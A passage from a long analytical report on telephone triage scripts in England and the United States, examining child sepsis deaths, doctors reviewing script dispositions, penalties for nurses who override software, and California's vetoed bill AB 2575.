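William was already twelve months old, so the rule for cold babies would not have covered him if the software applied the age limit literally. He would then have depended on the other two changes. Any age limit excludes some children who are almost the same as those it covers, and a handler who knows why the rule exists is better able to ask for help with a child just outside it.

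NHS England also widened the range of calls that handlers should pass to a clinician early, and promised more sepsis training. It wanted handlers to check that the caller accepted the disposition as reasonable, which is a sensible safeguard because the parent, unlike the handler, can see the child. It was also looking into adding an opening question about recent contact with the NHS, which would have been relevant to both boys. The plan provided for testing the software before release, but not for checking afterwards whether it was missing fewer children with sepsis.

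### The rules now

NHS Pathways still has no separate sepsis pathway. In a letter to a coroner dated 1 July 2026, NHS England (2026) explains that it has spread the relevant questions across the pathways for individual symptoms, so that they come up even if the caller has not thought of sepsis. For example, more than 100 pathways check for a rash that does not fade under pressure in a patient who cannot carry out normal activities. That combination leads to a category 2 ambulance response, the second most urgent.

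Handlers must seek advice from a clinician, or transfer the call, when they reach the limits of their knowledge. They must also do so when the caller cannot identify a main symptom, the information is incomplete or ambiguous, medicines or medical procedures complicate the triage, or the handler has recorded three "not sure" answers. The training slogan is "If in doubt, shout." The software licence requires clinical support to be available day and night.

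The "not sure" rule is useful because a handler can apply it without any medical knowledge, but it depends on handlers admitting doubt. In Sam's call, the nurse had not properly established three answers, about waking him, the rash and the blood. If she had been a call handler under today's rules and had entered "not sure" each time, she would have had to get help. She entered a definite answer each time, so the rule would not have applied.

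NHS England does not want to add a question for every risk. In another reply to a coroner, NHS England (2026) declined to mention previous neurosurgery in the on-screen notes that help handlers choose a pathway, because the system works from symptoms, not every possible procedure or condition. There is a practical case for this, since NHS England puts the system's use at more than 2.5 million assessments a month, and a question that added five seconds to each would take up more than 41,000 hours a year. But leaving unusual histories out of the script is defensible only if handlers reliably treat them as a reason to call a clinician, and the clinician is free to answer.

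### Three later deaths

On 22 July 2024, the parents of Oliver Shelley, 17, rang 999 and told the handler they thought he had meningitis. He had a rash that did not fade, was vomiting and was less conscious than normal. According to *Oliver Shelley* (Henderson, 2026), the handler could not decide which symptom to put first and asked a colleague whether there was a meningitis pathway. The call then went into a queue for a clinician, who was supposed to ring back within 20 minutes but took 1 hour and 41 minutes. By then his parents had taken him to hospital, where he died that night of meningococcal septicaemia.

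The coroner, Henderson, asked for a sepsis algorithm. NHS England replied that the pathways for rash, vomiting, headache and changed behaviour would each have produced a category 2 ambulance. If so, the handler would have got a better result by choosing any of the four.

However, the handler had also roughly followed the rules for a patient with several symptoms and no obvious main one. NHS England assumes in its instructions that a clinician will respond immediately, and it acknowledges in its letter that the software cannot take local delays into account. Passing on a difficult call is only safe if somebody picks it up quickly. When the queue is long, a handler needs a way to send an ambulance while waiting for advice. The ambulance service has since told staff to involve clinicians earlier and introduced technology to find the higher-risk patients in the queue.

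NHS England objects to a meningitis option on the grounds that the software does not diagnose. This is not entirely convincing, because the first module already makes an exception for a few conditions, such as stroke. A route for callers who suspect meningitis would extend that exception. It would have suited Oliver's parents, though it would not help parents who have no idea what is wrong.

Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother rang 999 and 111 over several days and described lips that had turned "a little blue" and a child fighting for every breath. Wiltshire (2026) found in *Theo Tuikubulau* that this information led to a category 1 response under the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which the local ambulance service used, and a category 2 response under NHS Pathways, which the 111 service used. NHS England had told the coroner that NHS Pathways had no question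 about blue or grey skin or lips, and that this sign did not trigger its most urgent response.

This is the clearest protocol error among these cases, because the caller volunteered the important fact and even a handler who followed the script perfectly would have reached the lower category. Category 2 may still be right for most children with these symptoms, and a disagreement between two scripts does not prove which one is better. The difference also depends partly on when the caller mentions the blue skin. In a June letter, NHS England (2026) confirmed that Theo would have received category 1 under the Medical Priority Dispatch System, but explained that this system also assigns category 2 when blue skin comes up only in later questions.

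Oscar Keenan was 30 days old when his parents rang 111 at 5.31am on 26 June 2024 because he was having difficulty breathing. The call ended with a referral for a GP to ring back within the hour. The GP did so and sent him straight to hospital, where he died of sepsis the same day. In *Oscar Keenan*, Leach (2025) judged that the algorithm did not assess deteriorating newborns effectively, and criticised "total reliance" on it.

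South Central Ambulance Service (2025), which took the call, reached a different conclusion. Its auditor, who reviewed the recording two days after Oscar's death, found that the handler should have used guidance already in the software to probe further and, if the answer was still unclear, asked a clinician. The parents' description of his breathing should have led to a category 2 ambulance.

The service took no part in the inquest, so the coroner reached her view without this evidence. The audit is more convincing on what the handler should have done, because it compared the recording with the software and the service was admitting a mistake by its own employee. But the coroner may still be right about the design, because if a worrying description of a newborn's breathing leads to an ambulance only when the handler consults extra guidance, some handlers will miss it.

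### Where following the script would have been enough

| Child | What went wrong in the call | Likely result of correct use |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | Nurse entered "no" to blood | Emergency department as soon as possible |
| William | Little probing, and questions poorly suited to sepsis | Unknown |
| Oscar | Little probing about breathing | Category 2 ambulance |
| Oliver | Handler chose no symptom pathway, and the clinician rang back late | Category 2 ambulance |
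| Theo | No question about blue lips | Category 2 ambulance, where the other system gave category 1 |

Better adherence would have brought faster help in three of the five cases, if the Ombudsman, the ambulance service and NHS England are right about what the software would have recommended. It would not have changed the response to Theo. These cases don't show how often better adherence would help in calls generally, because they are only five deaths, all of which led to published findings.

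It is not always clear whether the answer or the question was at fault. South Central Ambulance Service describes a woman with sore breasts who felt very unwell eight weeks after giving birth. The script included a question about whether she was breastfeeding. She was expressing milk, so the handler answered "no", and she was referred to a GP within six hours instead of getting a call from one within an hour. The GP thought six hours was too long because she had possible signs of sepsis. The handler's answer was literally correct but defeated the purpose of the question, and NHS England agreed to make the guidance clearer. A handler who understood that purpose could have answered "yes" without any change to the software.

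### What staff need before they can override

Unlike the 111 handlers, the NHS Direct nurse could change the disposition herself. She needed a habit of checking it, before ending the call, against everything she had heard. The Ombudsman's adviser suggested doing this by considering what the next service could do for the patient. An out-of-hours GP could examine Sam but could not give him fluids through a drip, so the referral risked delaying his arrival at hospital.

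Call handlers mostly have to recognise when they need help, which is more realistic than expecting them to recognise sepsis. But they still need some clinical knowledge, because they can't judge the importance of a sign they have never learned about. South Central Ambulance Service describes an earlier death in which a caller reported grey lips. The software did not take the colour into account, and the call taker did not understand its significance, so the patient got a slower ambulance.

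The service then sent all its call takers a memo and a case study about lip colour. A clinician later reported that a colleague had passed them a call specifically because of the patient's lip colour. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that people without clinical qualifications can learn to act on a particular sign that the script omits. The service also trains new staff to identify different breathing patterns from audio recordings. That seems more useful than telling them to use their judgement, because it gives them practice at what they will have to judge.

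Local training of this kind can also reach staff before the script changes. South Central had reported the problem with grey lips to NHS Pathways by July 2024, according to its guide to how it shares lessons. More than a year later, NHS England told the coroner in Theo's case that the software still had no question about grey lips.

### Hindsight, and the calls that nobody investigated

Everyone who reviewed these calls knew that the children had died, but some of their findings hardly depend on that knowledge. The nurse's "no" did not match what Mrs Morrish had told her, and would have been wrong even if Sam had recovered overnight. The view that the nurse should have foreseen a need for fluids is more likely to reflect hindsight, and the view that a clinician would have acted on William's cries is even more likely to.

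Crying is very common in calls about sick children. Hunt told the Commons that NHS 111 was taking 12 million calls a year and that sepsis killed about 1,000 children a year. If 40% of the calls were about children, as at NHS Direct, and the handler could hear crying in a third of those, that would make 1.6 million calls a year. Even if every child who died of sepsis was crying during one of them, only one in 1,600 of these calls would be about a child who was going to die of it. Sending all these children to hospital would add 1.6 million visits a year and delay treatment for others who are seriously ill, though many people would accept 1,600 needless visits to save one child. A clinician would therefore have to recognise something unusual in the cry, or combine it with other signs such as vomiting and a recent chest infection.

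Experts also disagree about how to reliably identify deterioration in infants and children. *Investigation report*, by England's health safety investigation body (HSSIB), examines the death of a three-month-old boy from septicaemia and notes that opinions vary both regionally and nationally.

The finding of poor probing, like the departures from the Danish index, needs a comparison with ordinary calls. South Central Ambulance Service audits at least three random calls a month for each member of staff who takes more than 200, and it lists effective probing among the skills that most often need improvement. These audits could provide the comparison, because auditors choose the calls without regard to the patient's outcome. Services would need to publish how often auditors find too little probing in calls about young children, and how often better probing would have changed the disposition.

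## A Midwestern nurse line where emergency doctors review the script's advice

Although the sepsis cases became public because help came too late, doctors who routinely review a script's advice more often find it too urgent than not urgent enough. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration*, Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026) report how often this happened on a nurse line that the Mayo Clinic's health system runs in Minnesota and Wisconsin.

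The nurses use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, as in the invented chest pain call. From October 2020 they could telephone an emergency doctor for a second opinion between 7am and 1am, and the service encouraged them to do so when the script advised immediate care. The doctor could agree with the script's disposition, upgrade it or downgrade it. Doctors had few guidelines and relied on clinical judgement. They occasionally asked to speak to the patient but usually decided from the nurse's account.

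By July 2024 the nurses had made 16,594 of these calls, or about 1% of all calls, assuming the line's present volume of more than 400,000 a year. The records include the doctor's recommendation for 15,196 of them.

### What the doctors changed

The doctors agreed with the script in 56% of the consultations, downgraded its advice in 34% and upgraded it in 10%. Fogelson and colleagues then looked for visits to the health system's emergency departments in the next 72 hours. About a third of the downgraded patients went anyway, and more than a quarter of the upgraded patients did not go. Of the patients who went, the departments discharged 92.2% of those downgraded and 88.5% of those upgraded.

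Those discharge rates leave out everyone who stayed at home. Judging how well the doctors sorted patients by risk requires the share of all patients in each group who went on to need hospital care. The study does not report that share, but readers can calculate it from the figures given.

| | Agreed | Downgraded | Upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 8,515 | 5,164 | 1,517 |
| Visited an emergency department within 72 hours | 72.8% | 32.1% | 72.7% |
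| Admitted | 247 | 43 | 42 |
| Kept for observation | 190 | 55 | 38 |
| Transferred to another facility | 161 | 33 | 23 |
| These three outcomes, as a share of visitors | 9.7% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| These three outcomes, as a share of all consultations | 7.0% | 2.5% | 6.8% |

Downgraded patients therefore ended up in hospital a little more than a third as often as the others, as one would expect if the doctors could tell who was at lower risk. The upgrades also look sensible, because the script recommended less urgent care for these patients than the doctor did, yet they needed hospital care about as often as the patients on whom doctor and script agreed.

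Some upgrades had nothing to do with how ill the patient was. If the script advised a visit within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the doctor had to choose between sending the patient to an emergency department and letting the patient wait longer.

### Why this is weak evidence

The main problem is that the doctors' advice changed who went to an emergency department, and a hospital is unlikely to admit somebody who stays at home. Suppose the doctors had no ability to judge risk and downgraded patients at random. If 9.7% of visitors in every group needed hospital care, and 32.1% of the downgraded patients visited, the share of downgraded patients who ended up in hospital would be

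0.321 × 9.7% = 3.1%.

The actual figure was 2.5%, so random downgrading could produce most of the gap between 2.5% and 7.0%.

The doctors probably did better than chance at choosing which callers to downgrade. People who go to an emergency department after a doctor has told them they don't need to are likely to be sicker than those who take the advice. If the doctors had downgraded callers at random, those who went anyway should therefore have been sicker than other visitors, but they needed hospital care slightly less often (7.9% against 9.7%).

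How much better the doctors did depends on how many of the patients who stayed at home needed hospital care. If none did, 2.5% of all downgraded patients needed it. If they needed it as often as those who came in, the figure was 7.9%. If every hospital stay counts as an emergency, the break-even rule for a single call makes downgrading a group at 2.5% risk worthwhile as long as a missed emergency is less than about 38 times as bad as a needless visit. At 7.9%, the limit is about 12 times. Many people would accept the downgrades at 2.5% but reject them at 7.9%.

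The hospital figures are also incomplete. Fogelson and colleagues could not see visits to hospitals outside the health system, and they counted hospital stays only when the patient arrived through an emergency department within three days. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, which covers 972,221 English calls from 2014 to 2017, suggests how much such a count can miss. In 42,204 of those calls, the child visited an emergency department within 48 hours and was admitted directly to hospital. In another 28,436, the child was admitted within a week but by another route or after a later visit. This second group made up 40% of these admissions, though the American share may be quite different.

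Some of the study's totals don't match. The number of agreed patients who visited is 5,705 in one place and 6,141 in another, and some patients appear more than once. Double counting may have inflated the hospital rates a little, but it would have to be very uneven to account for the whole gap.

Finally, nobody measured deaths, intensive care, or missed and delayed diagnoses. The calculation above counts an overnight hospital observation as a bad outcome even if the patient went home well, but it would leave out a downgraded patient who died at home.

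### Veterans and the doctors' rota

A study of American veterans avoids part of this problem by including callers who had little chance of speaking to a doctor. In *Standard Nurse Phone Triage vs Tele-Emergency Care Pilot*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 7,845 calls to a Veterans Affairs nurse line in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2021. The nurses used different software from the Mayo line's and had advised all these callers to seek care within 24 hours. In 1,202 cases, an emergency doctor then assessed the caller by telephone or video.

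The nurses chose which callers to refer to a doctor, so simply comparing those callers with the rest would be biased. Li and colleagues used the doctors' rota instead. Emergency doctors worked on the line when the hospital could spare them, and callers could not know whether one was on duty, so the rota came close to assigning doctors at random. Li and colleagues estimated that a consultation cut emergency visits within seven days from 35.2% to 17.7% and hospital admissions from 5.5% to 2.4%, though the confidence interval for the fall in admissions just reaches zero.

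The estimated effect on emergency visits may reflect more than the doctors' influence. Among all callers, 29.8% visited an emergency department when a doctor was scheduled and 35.1% when none was, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. But having a doctor scheduled raised the share of callers who had a consultation by only about 18 points. If each consultation reduced the chance of a visit by 17.5 points, the gap should have been about 3 points. Chance or some other difference between the days may explain the rest.

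No caller in either group died within 30 days, but with 1,202 consultations the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

University of Washington's *Study shows tele‑emergency care could ease strain on crowded EDs* (2026) describes a much larger and more reassuring analysis of 2.5 million calls to the veterans' nurse lines between 2018 and 2024. Emergency visits within a week fell from 45% to 28.5% among those who used the service, with no increase in deaths within 30 days. The results were about the same when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant took the doctor's place. The effect on whole facilities was smaller, perhaps because only 17% of eligible calls led to a consultation.

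However, these consultations gave patients treatment as well as a second opinion. Faiz, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Experiences With Tele-Emergency Care*, interviewed 14 doctors and a nurse practitioner who do this work. These clinicians could read patients' records, prescribe medicines and order tests. One described arranging a next-day scan for a patient with a headache who did not want to go to hospital. Several valued video because it let them see how a patient was managing at home. Some of the fall in emergency visits may therefore come from treating people remotely rather than from recognising that the script had been too cautious.

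### Why a cautious script mostly gets downgraded

The Mayo doctors made 3.4 downgrades for every upgrade, partly because the script had already advised immediate care in 11,114 of the 15,196 consultations (73%), so they often had little room to upgrade. Script writers also make triage scripts cautious on purpose, which produces over-triage even when everyone uses them correctly.

*An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains how this works in NHS Pathways. The questions continue until they reach a condition that the answers cannot safely exclude, and that condition determines the disposition. The Schmitt-Thompson chest pain protocol works in a similar way, since a single yes is enough to settle the level of care. Suppose a caller with a harmless problem faces 15 questions, and each has a 2% chance of producing a misleading yes. If these chances are independent, the share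 of harmless callers who get an urgent disposition is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 26%.

Each question may be reasonable, but the false alarms from all of them add up. A doctor can weigh one worrying answer against the reassuring ones, which the script does not do. If the man in the invented call had a ten-minute attack of pain, the script would send an ambulance, but a doctor might also consider that the pain began after he moved a sofa and gets worse when he presses on his ribs.

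The break-even rule also makes downgrades easier to justify than upgrades. Roughly halving the odds of an emergency can be enough for a downgrade, and callers mention many facts that might do that. When the risk is very low, an upgrade can require a fact that multiplies the odds by fifty, which callers rarely mention.

The complaints of the Mayo patients who reached an emergency department fit this explanation. Chest pain was the main complaint for 12.9% of the downgraded patients but only 2.1% of the upgraded ones. The script already treats most chest pain as urgent, so doctors could downgrade many of these calls but upgrade few.

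An alternative to reviewing individual calls is to make the script less cautious for everyone. *Evaluation of an after-hours call center (2014)* identified the children's algorithms most likely to produce nonessential emergency referrals and recommended reviewing them. The top three were fever (12.3%), vomiting without diarrhoea (8.2%) and head injury (8.2%). Sam Morrish had both fever and vomiting. Relaxing those algorithms would spare many families an unnecessary emergency visit, but it would also weaken the protection for the few children who are seriously ill. Reviewing each call gives the reviewer a chance to distinguish those children from the rest.

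There is little evidence on having emergency doctors review the script's advice for children. Connect with Care's *Use of Emergency Telemedicine Physicians for Telephone Triage Disposition of Pediatric Patients* summarises a study of the Mayo system's nurse line in 2019, before the period that Fogelson and colleagues covered. Nurses passed 882 of 8,559 calls about children to an emergency doctor, and 97.5% of the patients went home. The summary presents this as a sign that the doctors' advice was safe. But it is unclear whether the 97.5% covers all 882 children or only those who came to hospital, and a discharge rate cannot show whether a child should have come sooner.

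### Doctors behind call handlers in England

Scripts for people without clinical training have to be even more cautious, and doctors who review the advice they produce seem to change more of it. *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred* (Anderson and Roland, 2015) describes a four-month trial of this kind of review at the NHS 111 centre for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in 2014. When the call handler's software recommended an emergency department, one of four experienced GPs rang the patient back, often with the medical record open.

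The GPs reviewed 1,474 such calls and kept the emergency referral in 400 (27.1%). They sent 665 patients (45.2%) to an out-of-hours GP clinic or a minor injury unit, and advised self-care or another alternative for 409 (27.8%). In total, they downgraded 73% of the referrals. The Mayo doctors downgraded at most 46% of the calls in which the script had advised immediate care, an upper limit that assumes all their downgrades came from that group.

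The difference does not show that the English script was worse, because the GPs reviewed every eligible referral during their shifts, while the Mayo nurses chose which calls to discuss. Most of the GPs' downgrades also led to an examination outside a hospital. Anderson and Roland did not know what happened to the patients, and they acknowledge that some of those diverted may have had serious conditions.

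They calculate that the GPs cost £41,416 and could have saved emergency departments £52,528. That is a net saving of £11,112, but they leave out the cost of seeing 665 patients elsewhere. If those visits cost more than about £17 each, the scheme would have lost money overall.

In British Columbia, emergency doctors back up the nurses on the province's 8-1-1 health line. *Concordance between 8-1-1 HealthLink BC Emergency iDoctor-in-assistance* (Duncan, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier evaluation in which the doctors steered 72.1% of urgent callers away from emergency departments and urgent care clinics for at least the next 24 hours. They also sent 15.0% of the less urgent callers to an emergency department immediately. A service that had doctors review only urgent calls, to cut emergency visits, would miss the second group.

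### A second opinion compared with a nurse downgrading alone

None of this shows that nurses should downgrade more calls by themselves. STCC's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026), from the publisher of the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, says one purpose of the protocols is to let doctors safely delegate calls to nurses. On that reading, the script sets the limit of what the doctor has delegated, so it makes sense for a doctor to decide when a nurse wants to give less urgent advice than the script allows. According to *Implementation of After-Hours Nurse Line in an Academic Pediatric Endocrinology Practice*, after-hours services for children often work this way, with the doctor on call deciding whether an emergency referral is necessary.

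A second opinion also means that a nurse's mistaken downgrade keeps a seriously ill patient at home only if a doctor makes the same mistake. *Call Center Liability* reports that most malpractice errors in after-hours calls occur when the nurse makes the decision, such as sending a child to a clinic instead of an emergency department. Asking for a second opinion also puts the nurse's disagreement with the script on record, so she has less reason to pick a protocol that will produce the advice she already wants to give.

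But the doctor's opinion is not independent if it rests on what the nurse says. A doctor who relied only on the nurse's account of Sam Morrish would have heard that there was no blood in his vomit. The English GPs and the veterans' doctors avoided much of this risk by speaking to patients themselves. The Mayo doctors usually did not. It would be useful to have them speak to the patient in a random half of the calls they were about to downgrade, and see how often they changed their minds.

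A downgrade also depends on the patient getting the care the doctor recommends instead. Duncan and colleagues followed 17,188 calls in British Columbia. When the doctor told callers to go to an emergency department at once, 73% did so within 48 hours. When the doctor told them to see a family doctor as soon as possible, only 41% did so within a week without first going to an emergency department or into hospital. Some of the others will have recovered and some went to hospital, but some may have been unable to get an appointment. A patient whose call is downgraded to "see your family doctor today" may therefore wait a week, so the nurse should book the appointment before the call ends.

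## Kaiser Permanente advice nurses: when adherence is scored

The Mayo nurses' employer encouraged them to question the script by calling a doctor. Some advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, which provides healthcare to more than 9 million people in California, say that overriding their software can lower their performance scores. If that is true, they may have little freedom to override it in practice.

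The main source is The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), an investigation with the news site CalMatters. It draws on interviews with seven current and former nurses who answered advice and triage calls. Their union, the California Nurses Association, represents about 1,000 of Kaiser's call-centre nurses and was about to negotiate a new contract, so both the union and the company had an interest in what the investigation reported.

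### The nurses' account and Kaiser's denial

The nurses said that managers routinely criticise them or summon them to a meeting if they spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call length counts towards a monthly score. Calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers' only complaint about a call was its length. She had not seen anyone lose a job over call length.

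Managers also tell nurses to stick to a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. Pa Vue, another nurse, remembered losing marks for repeating advice to a patient with unusual symptoms and a possible heart problem. As a union representative in performance meetings, she had seen nurses get lower scores for using their professional opinion to override the software's recommendation, or for making an appointment without consulting a doctor.

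Vue's claim about overrides matters most here, but it is one person's account and does not distinguish upgrades from downgrades. Lowering a nurse's score for deciding alone to downgrade a call would fit the usual rule that a doctor should make that decision. It would be much harder to defend lowering a score for an upgrade, because the guide to the Schmitt-Thompson protocols lets nurses upgrade whenever they are concerned. Requiring a doctor's agreement before some appointments may also be a reasonable limit on what nurses can do alone.

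Kaiser told The Markup that it does not judge staff by their average call length or hold them to time limits. It said its evaluations help improve patient outcomes and that people oversee its tools, but it declined to give details of its systems. In the statements The Markup printed, Kaiser did not respond to Vue's claim about overrides.

The two accounts of call length may conflict less than they seem. Sanchez once stayed on a call for over an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, and worried that it would throw off her average for weeks. But if a nurse takes 600 calls a month averaging 12 minutes, one 65-minute call raises the monthly average by only about 5 seconds. Managers who question individual calls over 15 minutes would put much more pressure on her than an average would, and Kaiser could permit that while truthfully saying it ignores averages. The accounts still partly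 conflict, because the nurses also say call length affects their scores.

Nobody has shown that any of this harms patients. The nurses rarely find out what happens after a call, and when CalMatters asked the state regulator in 2024 for patients' complaints about Kaiser's call times, there were none. The lack of complaints is only slightly reassuring, since a patient can't know that the nurse left out a fourth piece of advice. In the clearest example of a loss, a nurse who feared a reprimand cut short a conversation with an elderly woman who had just learned that she was dying of cancer. The woman lost some comfort, but nothing suggests that she got the wrong disposition.

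### Dispatchers who follow the protocol to protect themselves

Two interview studies of ambulance dispatchers give a better idea of how audits and complaints affect decisions. In *Identifying patients at imminent risk of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Kirby, Voss and Benger (2023) examined what stops control-room staff from recognising patients who are close to cardiac arrest. In 2021 they interviewed 12 staff at two English ambulance services, then held a focus group with four of them. Both services used the Medical Priority Dispatch System, whose licence requires audits of how closely call-takers follow the script.

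The staff named the audits and a restrictive protocol as barriers. Audit scores affected whether staff could work overtime or apply for promotion. One participant said inexperienced call-takers were scared to deviate from the protocol because they would fail the audit, while experienced ones did so when they thought the patient needed it.

Others had found ways to get the information without failing. One asked the caller to look carefully and describe what the patient was doing, a question borrowed from the instructions for unconscious patients, because it was at least "scripted somewhere else". Another saved urgent questions until the software had produced a code, when staff could talk more freely. By then the answer can no longer affect the code, so the call-taker has to seek an upgrade separately.

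Staff faced other obstacles besides the audits. They often could not reach a clinician, and one described a delay of at least 15 minutes. Response targets also discouraged late upgrades, because the ambulance may already have missed its target by the time a patient is moved into the most urgent category. Some participants liked the protocol. One thought it did a really good job, and another found it reassuring when an audit confirmed that nothing had been missed before a cardiac arrest.

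These interviews are fairly good evidence that audits deter some staff from departing from the script, but poor evidence that more departures would save lives, because nobody checked what happened to the patients. The participants were volunteers, and before the interviews the researchers sent them a short film about their own earlier work, which had found that such patients got slower ambulances. The researchers had also chosen four themes in advance, including "Difficulties adhering to the dispatch protocol". The film and the choice of theme may have encouraged criticism. Kirby and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants' views conflict with the London study of upgrades, although that study was too small to be conclusive.

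In Oslo, fear of complaints seems to have been enough to make dispatchers follow the protocol, even without regular audits. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, researchers interviewed 13 nurses and two paramedics at the city's emergency centre in 2022. Half had worked there for two years or less. The Norwegian index is meant to leave room for clinical judgement, but many of these dispatchers followed it strictly and sent ambulances they thought unnecessary. During training, they had learned that they would face a complaint at some point. One called the protocol "your lifeline", and another recalled a supervisor saying that nobody gets credit for not sending an ambulance.

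The centre used to review real calls with each dispatcher every year, but had recently stopped because it was too busy. So if Kaiser stopped scoring adherence, its nurses might still follow the software for fear of a complaint or a lawsuit.

The Oslo dispatchers may also have been wrong about some of those ambulances, because they rarely learned what the patient's problem had been. An earlier study at the same centre found that 16% of the patients whom dispatchers identified as having a stroke actually had one. If missing a stroke is 20 times as bad as sending a needless ambulance, sending an ambulance is right whenever the risk of stroke is above about 4.8%, so it was easily justified on average. The risk will have been well below 16% on some calls, though, and the dispatchers may have been right about those.

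Deferring to the protocol had different results in the two places. The English staff described ambulances that came too slowly. The Norwegian staff described ambulances they thought were unnecessary, though most accepted over-triage as a way to avoid under-triage. Staff who are afraid to depart from a protocol will repeat its errors, whether it over-triages or under-triages.

### How a penalty changes the nurse's decision

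The break-even rule for a single call can include the nurse's own interests. As before, let p be the chance of an emergency and R the harm of missing one, measured in needless referrals. Now suppose that the nurse loses marks for every upgrade, and that this loss weighs as much with her as k needless referrals. She will upgrade only when

p > (1 + k) / (1 + R).

One of the English participants proposed a gentler system, in which auditors would consider whether a departure had led to a better result and not penalise good decisions. If the nurse loses marks only when the upgraded caller turns out not to have had an emergency, she will upgrade when

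p > (1 + k) / (1 + k + R).

The table gives both thresholds for R = 20.

| Weight of the lost marks (k) | Marks lost for every upgrade | Marks lost only when there was no emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 16.7% |

If a nurse minds the penalty for an override as much as she minds one needless referral, the risk of an emergency at which she upgrades a call therefore doubles. She would keep the software's disposition for a caller with a 7% chance of an emergency, even though that caller should get the more urgent one.

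Waiving the penalty for upgrades that prove right barely helps, because most upgrades worth making turn out to have been unnecessary. To bring the threshold back to 4.8%, the service would also have to reward successful upgrades by R times the penalty, or 20 times in this example. It would be simpler not to penalise upgrades at all.

Nobody has measured k, and it probably varies widely. A nurse who dreads missing a heart attack may upgrade a call even at the risk of a poor monthly score. The experienced English call-takers who deviated and accepted a failed audit seem to have reasoned this way.

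### The case for scoring, and a better audit

Employers have good reasons to score calls. Staff don't reliably report their own work, as the Norwegian study of intoxication calls showed, and only a recording reveals a skipped question. Skipping questions can be dangerous, and the Danish deaths suggest that departing from a protocol sometimes is too. A service also can't improve how its nurses use discretion if it never measures it. At NHS Direct, for example, nobody found out whether the cautious nurses or their colleagues were right.

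There is also a case for monitoring call length, because other callers are waiting and some may be seriously ill. A nurse who averages 15 minutes a call answers four callers an hour, compared with three at 20 minutes. But a fixed limit for every call puts the most pressure on nurses when a caller has several symptoms or needs an interpreter, which is when they are more likely to need extra questions.

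An employer can easily score how often nurses agree with the software, but that score is a poor measure of quality. The nurse who took the call about Sam Morrish would have scored well, because she accepted the recommendation the software produced from her wrong answer about blood. A nurse who rightly upgraded the caller with diabetes described in the NHS Direct interviews would lose marks.

A better audit would score the questioning separately from the decision. An auditor would listen to the recording without knowing the disposition or what happened to the patient, and check whether the nurse asked the necessary questions, followed up vague answers and recorded them accurately. Rewording a question or adding one would not lower the score. This score could reasonably affect pay and promotion, because nurses control it and can fix what lowered it. Auditing three calls a month for each of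 1,000 nurses, at 20 minutes a call, would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time auditors.

For the decision itself, the nurse would record a reason whenever she overrode the software. Clinicians who did not know the outcome would then judge whether the facts available during the call supported her decision. They should review a similar number of calls in which the nurse accepted the recommendation, since otherwise only nurses who override would face scrutiny. Reviewing these calls would also uncover cases where the nurse should have overridden the software. An employer could still discipline a nurse who repeatedly made unreasonable decisions, whether or not they matched the software's recommendations.

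The audit should include outcomes too, but an individual nurse's score should not. Suppose a nurse upgrades 20 calls a year because of something the software missed, and each of those callers has a 5% chance of an emergency. Every upgrade is right by the break-even rule, yet there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 callers will have an emergency. Across 1,000 such nurses, there would be about 1,000 emergencies among 20,000 upgrades. If the nurses could not pick out sicker callers and the usual risk was 1%, there would be only about 200. Kaiser is well placed to make this comparison because it treats many of the people who call its nurses.

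Nurses should also hear what happened to the patients they worried about. The English and Norwegian dispatchers wanted this kind of feedback but seldom got it.

### California's bill to protect overrides

In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill by Assemblymember Liz Ortega that would have directly addressed penalties for overrides. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions as its sponsors. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* records an Assembly vote of 48 to 15 in May. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September.

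The April 2026 version had three main parts. It would have required employers to tell staff that they could override clinical decision-support systems when they judged it appropriate for the patient, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). It would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on an override or on relying on the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). And if a patient sued over harm caused by such a system, its developer or the employer could not have avoided liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

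The liability rule addressed the problem that an employer could mark a nurse down for overriding the software and then, after a death, argue that she should have overridden it. Following a script is not a complete defence in England either, since the Ombudsman criticised Sam Morrish's nurse for not upgrading the software's recommendation.

National Nurses United (2026), the California nurses' national union, argued that clinicians increasingly encountered AI recommendations in routine care. In its own 2024 survey of more than 2,000 nurses, cited by The Markup, two-thirds said their assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction, but the survey does not show which was correct.

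The California Hospital Association opposed the bill, according to its *Bill Tracker*. It objected that a hospital could not have taken action against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". The word "solely" in the April version weakens this objection, because a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for skipping questions or ignoring what the caller told her. But if a nurse asked everything properly and then made a reckless decision, the only misconduct would be the override, and the hospital might have struggled to discipline her.

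Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled retaliation complaints, would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. This is a fair point about who should judge an override, and a later bill could meet it by having a panel of nurses and doctors decide the clinical question. Newsom did not discuss the liability rule in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

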